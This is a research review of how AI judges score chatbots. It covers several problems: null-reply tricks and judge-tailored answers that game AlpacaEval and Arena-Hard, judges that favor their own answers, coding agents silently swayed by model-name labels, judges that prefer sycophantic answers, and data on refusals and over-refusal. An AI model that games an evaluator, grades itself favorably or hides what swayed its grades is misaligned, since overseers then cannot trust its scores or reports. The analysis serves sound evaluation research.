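Part of the explanation is a fault that Remeli and Hardt call *echo*, in which a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. They added repetition to one answer in each of 500 pairs. When both answers were right or both were wrong, the repetition cut that answer's chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one was right, it had no clear effect. Less accurate models also tend to repeat themselves more, so a judge that dislikes repetition will favor the more accurate models even when it can't use correctness to choose between answers.

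This is compatible with the evidence that style affects verdicts, partly because the judges had different tasks. Remeli and Hardt's judges had to identify the correct answer to questions that had only one, while Arena-Hard's judges choose the better answer. In the 2024 experiment, the wrong answers contained one false statement among many true ones.

The models also differed. Remeli and Hardt kept only models at least one percentage point apart in accuracy, and many were much further apart. Feuer and colleagues mostly compared versions of one small model, which had similar knowledge but wrote differently. To see why this matters, suppose a judge adds 0.5 to a model's log-odds of winning for every 10 points of accuracy by which it leads, and 0.4 for tidier formatting.

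- A plain model that is 30 points more accurate than a tidy one has log-odds of 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, and wins 75% of comparisons.
- A plain model that is 2 points more accurate has log-odds of 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and wins only 43%.

The judge's bias is the same in both cases, but it reverses the models' order only when they are close. Brocai and Becker (2026) make a similar argument in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, from a simulation and two sets of texts with human ratings. Position bias, circular preferences and disagreement with human labels arise mostly on closely matched pairs, where a wrong verdict does little harm to the overall ranking. They therefore think the usual tests make judges look worse than they are, and recommend testing close and distant pairs separately.

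That is reassuring for a leaderboard that ranges from very weak to very strong models. It is less reassuring for a researcher testing whether a new training method beats the old one, because the two resulting models will usually have similar knowledge and may well differ in style.

### What preference training changes

Training on preferences can produce this situation. To see what else changes when a model's Arena-Hard score rises, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks and more than 150,000 test items. It separately scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety, as stand-ins for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different set of example conversations, before and after direct preference optimization.

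| Training conversations | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled, while its world knowledge declined slightly and changes in its instruction following were within the margin of error. Anyone who saw only the Arena-Hard score would think the model had improved enormously.

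The safety results are less favorable to the paper's argument, because safety improved in all three cases and improved most where the Arena-Hard score rose most. Three small models trained on one preference dataset can't establish a relationship either way. World knowledge is also a poor stand-in for honesty, since a model can know a fact and still misstate it. The table does show that a large rise in a general preference score can come with small gains or losses in the attributes people hope it represents.

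### Writing for the judge

A developer can also deliberately tailor answers to the judge's preferences. Li, Zhou and colleagues estimated which properties each judge favored, then told models to write answers with the judge's three favorite properties for that kind of prompt, or with its three least favorite. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the instruction to use the favorite properties was enough to raise GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 50.00% to 81.94%.

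Win rates rose much less with GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2.0's official judge, by 2.76 points at most. Writing against the judge's preferences had a far larger effect, lowering GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate from 50.00% to 22.08%. Strong chat models probably already wrote in a way the judge preferred, which left little to gain. When two of the researchers acted as judges on a sample of 80 prompts, the favored properties raised win rates by at most 3.75 points.

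Other researchers showed in 2024 that a program giving the same meaningless reply to every prompt could get a high score on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The reply confused the judge about which part of the text it was supposed to evaluate. This is not a very practical way to cheat, because anyone who looked at the stored answers would notice at once. But it is strong evidence against the benchmarks' validity, since no preference for clear writing or good formatting could explain a win for an answer with no content.

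It is unclear whether Arena-Hard 2.0 would still reward such a reply. Its newer judges may well detect the 2024 version of the trick, but the benchmark still puts the answers and the judge's instructions into one text, which made the trick possible. Style control doesn't prevent it, because the trick doesn't depend on length or formatting. Rejecting any model that gives the same reply to unrelated prompts would stop the crudest form.

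Tuning a model to a judge's preferences is harder to rule out, since the result looks like an ordinary set of good answers. Style control removes the gain from the features it counts, but not from a friendlier or more confident tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo was easily swayed as a judge in 2024, and the small, cheap judges used now may have the same problem. Human voting doesn't fully prevent such tuning from working either, as Meta's submission of a specially tuned Llama 4 Maverick to Chatbot Arena showed in 2025. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimized to win comparisons, so their encouraging result may not hold for such models.

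## The judge's own leanings

Researchers can count words and headings and correct a score for them, but a judge's preferences about what an answer should do are harder to correct for. Arena-Hard's instructions include helpfulness as a criterion, but they don't cover whether a polite refusal can be the better answer, or which of two defensible opinions should win. On such points the judge has to use a standard it learned in training, which nobody chose for the benchmark.

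### Measuring self-preference

The best-studied part of that standard is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers or those of related models. A strong model may pick its own answers often because they are better, so how often it does so is not enough to measure self-preference.

One way to separate the two is to have other judges read the same answers. *UDA* (2025) did this on Arena-Hard and found that some judges overrated their own answers and others underrated them, with differences ranging from −38% to +90%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three "gold" judges (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a stand-in for true quality.

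*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares only answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average ratings were within 0.25 points. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, with the models' names hidden. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.

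They then subtracted a baseline. To measure it, they had each model judge pairs of equally good answers, neither of which was its own. They designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the model chose the target both times. The table gives six of the 20 results.

| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Chose the target both times | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
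| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

These differences can be converted into win rates. LongCat chose the target in both orders in 43.4% of the outside pairs and presumably chose the other answer about as often, which leaves 13.2% where its choice depended on the order. If the order also decided 13.2% of the comparisons involving its own answers, LongCat won 74.1% of them and lost 12.7%. Counting a split as half a win, it gave itself a win rate of 80.7% against equally good answers, a lead of about 250 Elo points. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself only 27.1%.

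Eight of the 20 models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three did neither. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported the study under a headline about smarter models not being fairer judges, but left out the nine that favored other models. The headline is fair, because of the 13 models that could pick the clearly better of two unequal answers at least 80% of the time, ten still had a bias of more than eight points for or against their own answers. Yang and colleagues sometimes go further and suggest that stronger models favor themselves more, but they found no significant correlation between self-preference and the quality of a model's answers.

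Even versions of the same model can differ a lot. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was almost neutral, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 favored itself by 22.6 points, so a developer would have to test each new judge. The study also provides little evidence about the judges that leaderboards use. The researchers left GPT and Gemini models out of the 20 they tested because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the answers, but the official judges for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard come from those two families.

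### What self-preference consists of

A judge may favor its own answers without recognizing them. Subtracting the baseline seems unlikely to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline uses an arbitrary target, so it mostly measures how consistently a judge chooses. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still pick its own answers more often than the target. Some of LongCat's 30.7 points could come from a preference for the style it writes in. *Beyond the Surface* supports this explanation, since it found that a model's response style and later training both affected its self-preference.

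The ratings also add some uncertainty. GPT-5's and Gemini's ratings had a correlation of 0.66. When three experts grouped answers by quality in deliberately difficult cases, they agreed with the automatic method about whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of pairs. Some of a judge's apparent bias may therefore just be disagreement with GPT-5 and Gemini.

A common explanation for self-preference is familiarity. *Play Favorites* (2025) and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) both cite evidence that judges give better marks to text they find predictable. A model's own writing is very predictable to it, which would explain a bias in its own favor. But if familiarity were the whole explanation, every model would favor itself, and nine of the 20 did the opposite.

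Familiarity could also benefit models related to the judge. Developers often train a chatbot on answers written by another company's model. If a model from that company serves as the judge, it may reward the style the chatbot learned, an effect called *preference leakage*. As Tech Times points out, outsiders can rarely check for this because most laboratories don't disclose their training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for those of related models.

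### When the judge can see a name

Benchmarks usually hide which model wrote each answer, but a developer who asks a coding agent to grade a file of answers may leave the names in. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested how these names affect the choices of two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. Each agent received files with ten questions and had to pick the best of four answers to each. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the files attributed them to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers shuffled these labels for every question, so an agent that ignored them would choose each label 25% of the time.

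Both agents preferred answers labeled with the name of a more capable model. On everyday requests, Claude Code also chose answers labeled Claude Opus 3 more often than those labeled GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the Opus label in 37% of cases and the GPT-4o label in 26%, while Codex treated the two labels equally.

An agent might believe that its own company's model is better, so the researchers asked the underlying models to rate how well each labeled model would perform. For everyday requests, Claude Opus 4.7 rated OpenAI's GPT-4o above Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, and GPT-5.4 rated Claude Opus 3 slightly above GPT-4o. This makes it more likely that the agents favored their own company's name, although the evidence for Codex is weak. GPT-5.4 showed no such bias in the study's other tests, and a third agent, based on Alibaba's Qwen, favored the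 Anthropic labels despite having no tie to the company.

When the researchers told the two agents to load only the columns appropriate for an objective assessment, the bias disappeared in Claude Code but remained in Codex. A stricter instruction to load only the questions and answers removed it in both, presumably because the agents then never saw the names. A user would be unlikely to notice the bias without running such a test, because in 1,500 grading sessions, none of the agents' messages to the user indicated that the labels had affected the grades.

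Lukassen and colleagues found a similar weakness in typed decision models, the cheaper judges that return only probabilities. Several chose the worse answer when it was labeled with a famous model's name, despite instructions to ignore names.

Favoring a company's name and favoring its models' writing may be separate biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked down its own unlabeled answers in Yang and colleagues' study, while Claude Opus 4.7 favored text labeled as Anthropic's even though it was no more Anthropic's than the alternatives. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but hiding names can't remove a bias that depends on the text.

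### Refusals

Refusals test the judge's standard more directly, because the judge has to decide whether declining a request is better than fulfilling it. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers that users had already voted on. A classifier identified ethical refusals, where the model declines because the request may be harmful or improper, and technical refusals, where it declines because it lacks an ability or some information, such as current news.

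Users chose ethical refusals 8% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. These figures exaggerate the gap because users declared far more ties. Even among ordinary answers, 31% of user votes were ties, against 9% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 3% of Llama's. Counting each tie as half a win, as most benchmarks do, gives a fairer comparison.

| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
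| Ethical refusals, wins only | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals, ties as half | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusals, wins only | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical refusals, ties as half | 35.5% | 34% | 28.5% |
| Ordinary answers, ties as half | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |

GPT-4o's score for ethical refusals is then 12 points above the users' instead of 23, and Llama's is 6 points above. The gap is smaller but still convincing, because the judges were no more generous than users toward technical refusals. Users scored ethical refusals 7 points below technical ones, while both judges scored them at least 6 points above, so the judges evidently responded to the reason for refusing.

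Ethical refusals might differ from other answers in length or in how closely they follow the prompt, so Pasch also ran regressions that control for both. With ties again counted as half a win, an ethical refusal lowered an answer's score by about 30 points with users, 20 with Llama and 9 with GPT-4o. Both judges still preferred an ordinary answer to an ethical refusal in most cases.

Pasch argues that the judges reward refusals because companies train the same models to refuse harmful requests. This is plausible, but the study did not examine the judges' training. The voters also had a reason to dislike refusals, since they had written the prompts and presumably wanted them answered. Pasch doesn't say whether the judges or the voters were right, and the data can't settle it because they don't separate sensible refusals of dangerous requests from overcautious refusals of harmless ones.

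The effect on a leaderboard is probably small. Ethical refusals made up less than 3% of the answers, and a gap of 12 points on 3% of prompts changes a model's overall score by less than half a point. For a model that refused every tenth prompt, the difference would be 1.2 points, about as much as the score changed on a rerun in Yorke's experiment. The effect on training is a greater concern, because a chatbot trained on GPT-4o's verdicts would learn to refuse more readily than one trained on users' votes. Refusing on ethical grounds is still common, and most of the models tested in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) justified their refusals that way. But both of Pasch's judges date from 2024, and newer ones may treat refusals differently.

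### Political leanings in reward models

Researchers have examined political opinions more closely in reward models than in judges. Developers usually build both from language models and train them on similar human preferences, so a leaning found in one is a reason to test for it in the other. But the other may not have it, because a judge follows written instructions, while a reward model typically scores each answer without any.

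Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three open reward models they tested gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, although these also differed in their training data. The preference for left-leaning statements was strong on climate change, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation.

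An obvious possible cause of the left lean is people's political preferences in the training data. To remove that influence, the researchers trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections of facts, excluded the little political content they found, and trained models of three sizes on each. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models still scored left-leaning statements higher. Superficial wording could explain the result for one collection but not for the other three. On subjects such as climate change, some left-leaning statements may have been closer to the scientific evidence, but the researchers did not determine the cause.

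In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models questions from American opinion surveys and converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages, such as 70% for "agree" and 30% for "disagree". Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The match was poor for some religious groups and for people with more extreme political views. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

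A simple leaning to the left would not predict these groups. At least two of the reward models, UltraRM and one from OpenAssistant, seem to be in both studies, so the difference probably comes partly from the method. Fulay and colleagues measured which of two positions scored higher, whereas Elle measured how closely two sets of percentages matched. A reward model that gave every option nearly the same score would match whichever group was most evenly divided, whatever its members believed. Elle also tried to steer the reward models toward particular groups by adding a description to the prompt, but found no evidence that this worked.

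### Where judges put the political center

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested judges directly. It places chatbots in political role-play, and three judges rate how strongly each reply expresses ten values, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority. A formula combines these ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Khetan and Khetan chose judges that had differed politically in their earlier tests: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between them.

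The panel rated three control answers for calibration. The left-leaning answer scored +50.1 on average, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. The judges clearly distinguished the three positions, but they placed the balanced answer 35 points from the left-leaning one and 78 points from the right-leaning one. A chatbot that scores +15 may therefore be no further left than the control answer meant to be neutral.

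Because the test used only one control answer of each kind, the error could lie in the answers themselves. The "balanced" one may have leaned left, or the right-leaning one may have been more extreme than its counterpart. The weights in the formula could also shift the center. These judges rated political values, so the test doesn't show that they would choose the left-leaning answer if asked which was better.

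### Panels, hidden names and explicit criteria

A panel of judges from different companies can dilute a bias that only one of them has. If LongCat judged its own answers alongside two neutral judges, its 30.7-point lead would shrink to about 10. Leaving LongCat off the panel would remove the lead. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how chatbots treat countries in international conflicts, takes this approach by using Claude as the judge and testing no other Anthropic models.

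Averaging can't remove a leaning that all the judges share. In the PoliticsBench calibration, the standard deviation of the scores for the balanced answer was only 1.6 points, so the three judges all placed it at about +15 despite their supposed political differences. Khetan and Khetan take the panel's high agreement as a sign that no single judge dominates the results, but three judges with the same bias would also be expected to agree.

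Hiding names works well against biases that depend on the name, as the strict instruction did for both coding agents. It can also help show whether such a bias affected the scores. When *Poli-Bias* masked the countries' names in a sample of answers, the judges' scores hardly changed, which suggests that favoritism toward particular countries had little effect on them. Those judges had to rate five specific kinds of inconsistency and support each rating with quotations, which probably left them less room to apply their own standard than if they had been asked to pick the better answer.

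Explicit criteria also reduced self-preference, though only partly. Yang and colleagues had four models that strongly favored their own answers compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most criteria won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been less than 20%. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

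Some developers put sample verdicts in the instructions to show a judge what they want, but these samples can bias the judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied judges that accept or reject single answers to questions about videos. When most of the sample verdicts were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. Samples that were mostly rejections did not make it correspondingly strict.

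Another remedy corrects the judge's verdicts afterwards, without changing the judge itself. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) compares the judge's confidence with human choices for many kinds of answer pairs. If a judge is 80% confident in answers from its own model family, but people choose those answers only 65% of the time, the method lowers the judge's confidence to match. Across five sets of human preferences, it reduced such errors and made the judge better at predicting people's choices.

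This treats every systematic difference between a judge and the voters as the judge's mistake. That is reasonable for self-preference, since a leaderboard shouldn't reward a model for resembling its judge. But for ethical refusals, the same correction would lower GPT-4o's 40.5% toward the users' 28.5%, even when refusing was the right response.

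## When a comparison can register a difference in values

Even a judge that agreed with voters on every pair of answers might reveal nothing about a model's values. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to give more weight to personal autonomy, and its answers about assisted dying, drug laws and refusing medical treatment all change. We can learn this from its new win rate only if six conditions hold:

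- Some of the prompts give the chatbot a reason to weigh autonomy against something else.
- Its answers differ from the baseline answers in how much weight they give autonomy.
- The judge notices the difference.
- The judge prefers the side that people prefer.
- The effect is still visible after averaging over all the prompts.
- The chatbot behaves the same way outside the test.

### How many prompts touch on values

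The 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0 are all coding or mathematics problems, so autonomy hardly ever comes up. Honesty can come up, because a model that fails to solve a problem can either report the failure or present a wrong answer as correct. The first version was little better, since more than half of its prompts fall under coding and debugging, according to *WildBench* (2024).

AlpacaEval covers more of everyday life. For *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024), GPT-4o sorted its prompts into ten categories.

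| Category | Share of AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|
| Factual questions | 24.3% |
| How-to and other guides | 20.6% |
| Business, technical and scientific writing | 12.7% |
| Recommendations and advice | 12.1% |
| Creative writing | 11.8% |
| Coding | 6.7% |
| Puzzles and logic | 3.5% |
| Mathematics | 3.2% |
| Argument, debate and persuasion | 2.7% |
| Other | 2.2% |

The argument category contains about 22 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, but it is only a rough guide to how many involve values. One prompt is a request for an essay blaming Romeo for how the play ends, which would reveal little about a model's priorities. Another is a question about whether the ATF, the US firearms regulator, is a violation against the American people. It is the only direct question about a contested political issue in a sample of 100 prompts. About five others come close, such as a request to defend Putin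 as his lawyer and a question about why someone might pay more at a local shop. By this count, between 1% and 6% of AlpacaEval, or roughly 8 to 50 prompts, give a model a real opportunity to express a value.

The share is harder to estimate for the 250 creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0. About a dozen of the 100 sampled AlpacaEval prompts ask for creative writing, and two of those touch on values: a metal song about loving Jesus and a story about football teams campaigning against discrimination. The same proportion would give about 40 of Arena-Hard's 250 prompts, although a dozen prompts is a very small sample. Creative writing is also weak evidence of values, because a model can write a devout song for a user without giving religion any priority elsewhere. Probably far fewer than 40 of the prompts make a model choose a side itself.

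Human voters ask about a wider range of subjects, but many of their prompts are also technical. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) grouped the prompts in a Chatbot Arena dataset and found that about 30% concerned programming.

### Whether the two answers differ

A prompt about assisted dying doesn't help distinguish two chatbots' values if both take the same position. This may happen often, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different language models give very similar answers even to open-ended questions.

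*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding how the paired answers in a preference dataset differ. It distinguishes *measurable preferences*, differences that occur between the paired answers, from *expressed preferences*, differences that predict the vote. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the votes can't show which values people prefer.

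The method has four steps:

1. A program converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A small neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with only about four active for a typical pair. This limit encourages each feature to stand for one recognizable difference.
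3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the answers apart, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its values.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the votes.

The regression has the form

P(A is chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *βz* + *γℓ*))

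where *z* is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and *ℓ* is the difference in length. The coefficient *β* shows whether people tend to choose answers with the feature when length is equal. The researchers then convert it into a change in win rate. As with other regressions of this kind, a feature may go along with people's choices without causing them.

The first three steps don't use the votes, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to label it. To test whether the features meant something to people, the researchers used 5,000 pairs for which annotators had explained their choices. About 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33% for random inactive features.

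### PRISM and Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators received the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values, but the answers they saw varied in quite different ways between the two datasets.

PRISM collected answers from 21 language models. On subjects such as abortion and religion, the answers differed mainly in whether the model engaged with the question or declined, and in how neutral it sounded. Community Alignment instructed a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values. Those answers differed in content, such as whether they emphasized sustainability, tradition, community or personal well-being. Asking one model for variety in values therefore produced more of it than using many models.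 A benchmark that compares each model's usual answer with a baseline is closer to PRISM, and probably measures mostly style and willingness to answer.

Even when answers differ in values, people may choose between them on other grounds. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Judging by the examples, people were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely reason, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. A model trained on these votes might still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant.

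### What Arena votes can measure

Movva and colleagues found 22 features on Chatbot Arena that they could describe reliably. Nearly all concern format, tone or willingness to do what the user asked. The table lists some of them.

| Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Gives detailed explanations and ethical reasoning instead of a minimal reply | −2 |
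| Says it is an AI without personal experiences or opinions | −3 |
| Contains no sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Refuses the request | −31 |

None of the 22 is a position on a moral or political question. The method looks for only 32 features, so it can miss rare differences. When the researchers allowed 128 on Community Alignment, the number of distinct features rose from 24 to 72. Some pairs of Arena answers surely take opposite positions, but such differences seem to have little effect on the votes overall. The features predicted Arena votes with a score of 0.700, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the votes, which could use anything in the prompts and answers, reached only 0.716.

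Refusals are the clearest case in which the votes reflect something like a value. The penalty of 31 points is close to the 30 points Pasch found for ethical refusals in a separate analysis of Arena votes. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one model typically declined a sexual or otherwise objectionable request and the other fulfilled it. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that fulfilled the request.

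Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained a small reward model on the result, and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Trained on the original votes, the model chose correctly on 8.9% of the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 votes reversed, it reached 46.2%. Its performance on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

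The same reversals moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The shifts would probably be smaller on the full leaderboard, which also includes the coding and mathematics questions that the researchers tried to remove. Still, a difference in values can affect a preference score if it is common and obvious and people feel strongly about it.

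Reversing the votes assumes that the refusals were right, which is debatable in some cases. One user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers, and many people would consider this harmless dark comedy.

### Whether the judge notices, and which side it takes

Most differences in values are less obvious than a refusal, and judges often miss subtle ones. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested missed about two thirds of overclaims. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested how well 14 language models could predict which of two pieces of writing people preferred on subjective grounds. The models averaged 53.9% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The best result on English texts was 68.7%, and models built to reason before answering were not consistently better.

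Newer judges also agree poorly with human votes when the answers come from strong models. Lushtaku and colleagues compared several judges from 2026 with human votes on 100 English prompts, using answers from 20 chatbots that appear often in recent Arena data. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.17. Disagreement between people partly explains these low scores. When the researchers voted again on 200 prompts themselves, their agreement with the original voters was only 0.2.

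A judge that notices a difference may still choose the answer that people don't prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared model judges with people on sycophantic answers, which flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. People chose these answers about 50% of the time, and the judges chose them about 75–85% of the time. These judges would therefore choose a chatbot's answers more often if it became more sycophantic, but people would not.

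People choosing between two stances may do so for reasons that have little to do with the stances. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o infer one or more reasons for each of 18,319 early Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4o cited clarity in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. These are guesses, since the voters had not given their reasons, but 50 other people who saw some of the pairs selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" 8% of the time.

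If the new chatbot's argument for assisted dying beats the baseline's argument against it, it most likely won because it was clearer or fuller.

### What is left after averaging

Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 500 prompts involve values, a share of 2%, which is within the range estimated for AlpacaEval. On these ten prompts, a model switches from a stance that the judge prefers 40% of the time to one that it prefers 60% of the time. Its answers to the other 490 prompts are as good as before. The model now expects to win six of the ten comparisons instead of four, so its score changes by

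2 / 500 = 0.4 points.

Even if the model went from losing all ten comparisons to winning all ten, its score would rise by only 2 points. The standard error of a win rate near 50% on 500 prompts is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.2 points,

so a complete reversal on every prompt about values is smaller than the ordinary sampling error. Simply rerunning the judge moved the score in Yorke's experiment by more than 0.4 points.

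A researcher can reduce the sampling error by comparing the two versions prompt by prompt. If the model gave the same answers to the other 490 prompts, any change in the score beyond rerun variation would have to come from the ten. But retraining usually changes most of a model's answers at least a little, so a gain of 0.4 points could just as well come from tidier lists.

Dilution greatly increases the number of prompts needed to detect the switch. If every prompt involves the value, about 95 prompts for each version are enough to detect a change from 40% to 60% four times out of five. In a general benchmark where only 2% of prompts involve the value, the same change moves the overall score by 0.4 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 245,000 prompts for each version. Both figures assume that the verdicts on the two versions are independent, and comparing the versions prompt by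 prompt would require fewer prompts.

The example is also optimistic about how well the judge detects the change in stance. If 40% and 60% are people's preferences and the judge's agreement with people is 0.17, the highest figure Lushtaku and colleagues report, each lead shrinks to roughly a sixth. The judge would then prefer the old stance about 48% of the time and the new one about 52%, and the score would move by less than a tenth of a point.

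Reporting a separate win rate for the ten prompts would avoid the dilution. But with so few prompts, its standard error would be about 16 points, so even the switch from 40% to 60% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Whether the behavior holds outside the test

Even if the score showed that the chatbot now favors autonomy in its answer about assisted dying, that would be evidence of an opinion, but not yet of a value. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have no matched prompts to show whether a model applies the same priority to another subject. They also judge a single reply, so they can't show whether the model keeps its position when the user argues back. A developer would need a test designed to check both.

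### One score for many sets of values

Because of these limits, models with very different values can get the same score. Here are three invented models on the benchmark of 500 prompts.

| Model | Wins on 490 ordinary prompts | Wins on 10 prompts about values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 290 | 10 | 60% |
| B | 295 | 5 | 60% |
| C | 300 | 0 | 60% |

Models A and C have opposite results on every prompt about values. Model C wins 61.2% of the ordinary comparisons instead of 59.2%, which offsets its results on those prompts. A slightly better layout could produce that increase.

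A model can win exactly five of the ten prompts in 252 different ways. One model might win the prompts about autonomy and lose those about honesty, while another does the reverse, and readers can't tell from the total which prompts each model won. A lower score is no more informative about values, since a model could lose a few points by becoming less clear while its values stayed the same or improved.

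The overall ranking can also be a poor guide to qualities that matter in far more votes. Vodrahalli and colleagues calculated separate Elo ratings from the votes in which a particular quality seemed to matter. Conciseness was a likely reason for 15% of votes. GPT-4 ranked first overall but third for conciseness, where GPT-3.5 came first. Google's PaLM 2 ranked sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness. The overall ranking is likely to be an even worse guide to a value that affects perhaps 2% of prompts.

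### Screening out grossly bad values

A defender of general scores could accept all this and still argue that they screen out the worst models, since a chatbot that insulted its users or lied in every answer would surely not reach the top of a leaderboard. There is good evidence for the part about insults. In an experiment by Feuer and colleagues, making every answer rude and sarcastic lowered a model's Arena-Hard score by 96%.

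The comparison registered the rudeness because it appeared in every answer and the judge disliked it. But a model may have terrible values that appear only when someone asks about a particular group of people or wants help with a crime. If it used to win half of the ten prompts about values and now loses all ten because its answers are abhorrent, it has five fewer wins, and its score falls by one point. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, its score may not fall.

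Arena's ranking can reward worse values. Its voters punish refusals, so a model that agrees to write almost anything can rise. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on unsafe pairs, newer models with high overall ratings tended to lose the most Elo points. The researchers think this is because those models refuse less often. Model judges tolerate refusals more than voters do, so they may be better at screening for values, as long as the prompts include harmful requests.

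Other datasets show that people's choices can penalize harmful answers. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, fulfilling a harmful request lowered the win rate by 34 points. A developer who wants to screen out dangerous models would do better to use prompts like these, state a criterion for harm and score the results separately.

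## Whose preferences the average represents

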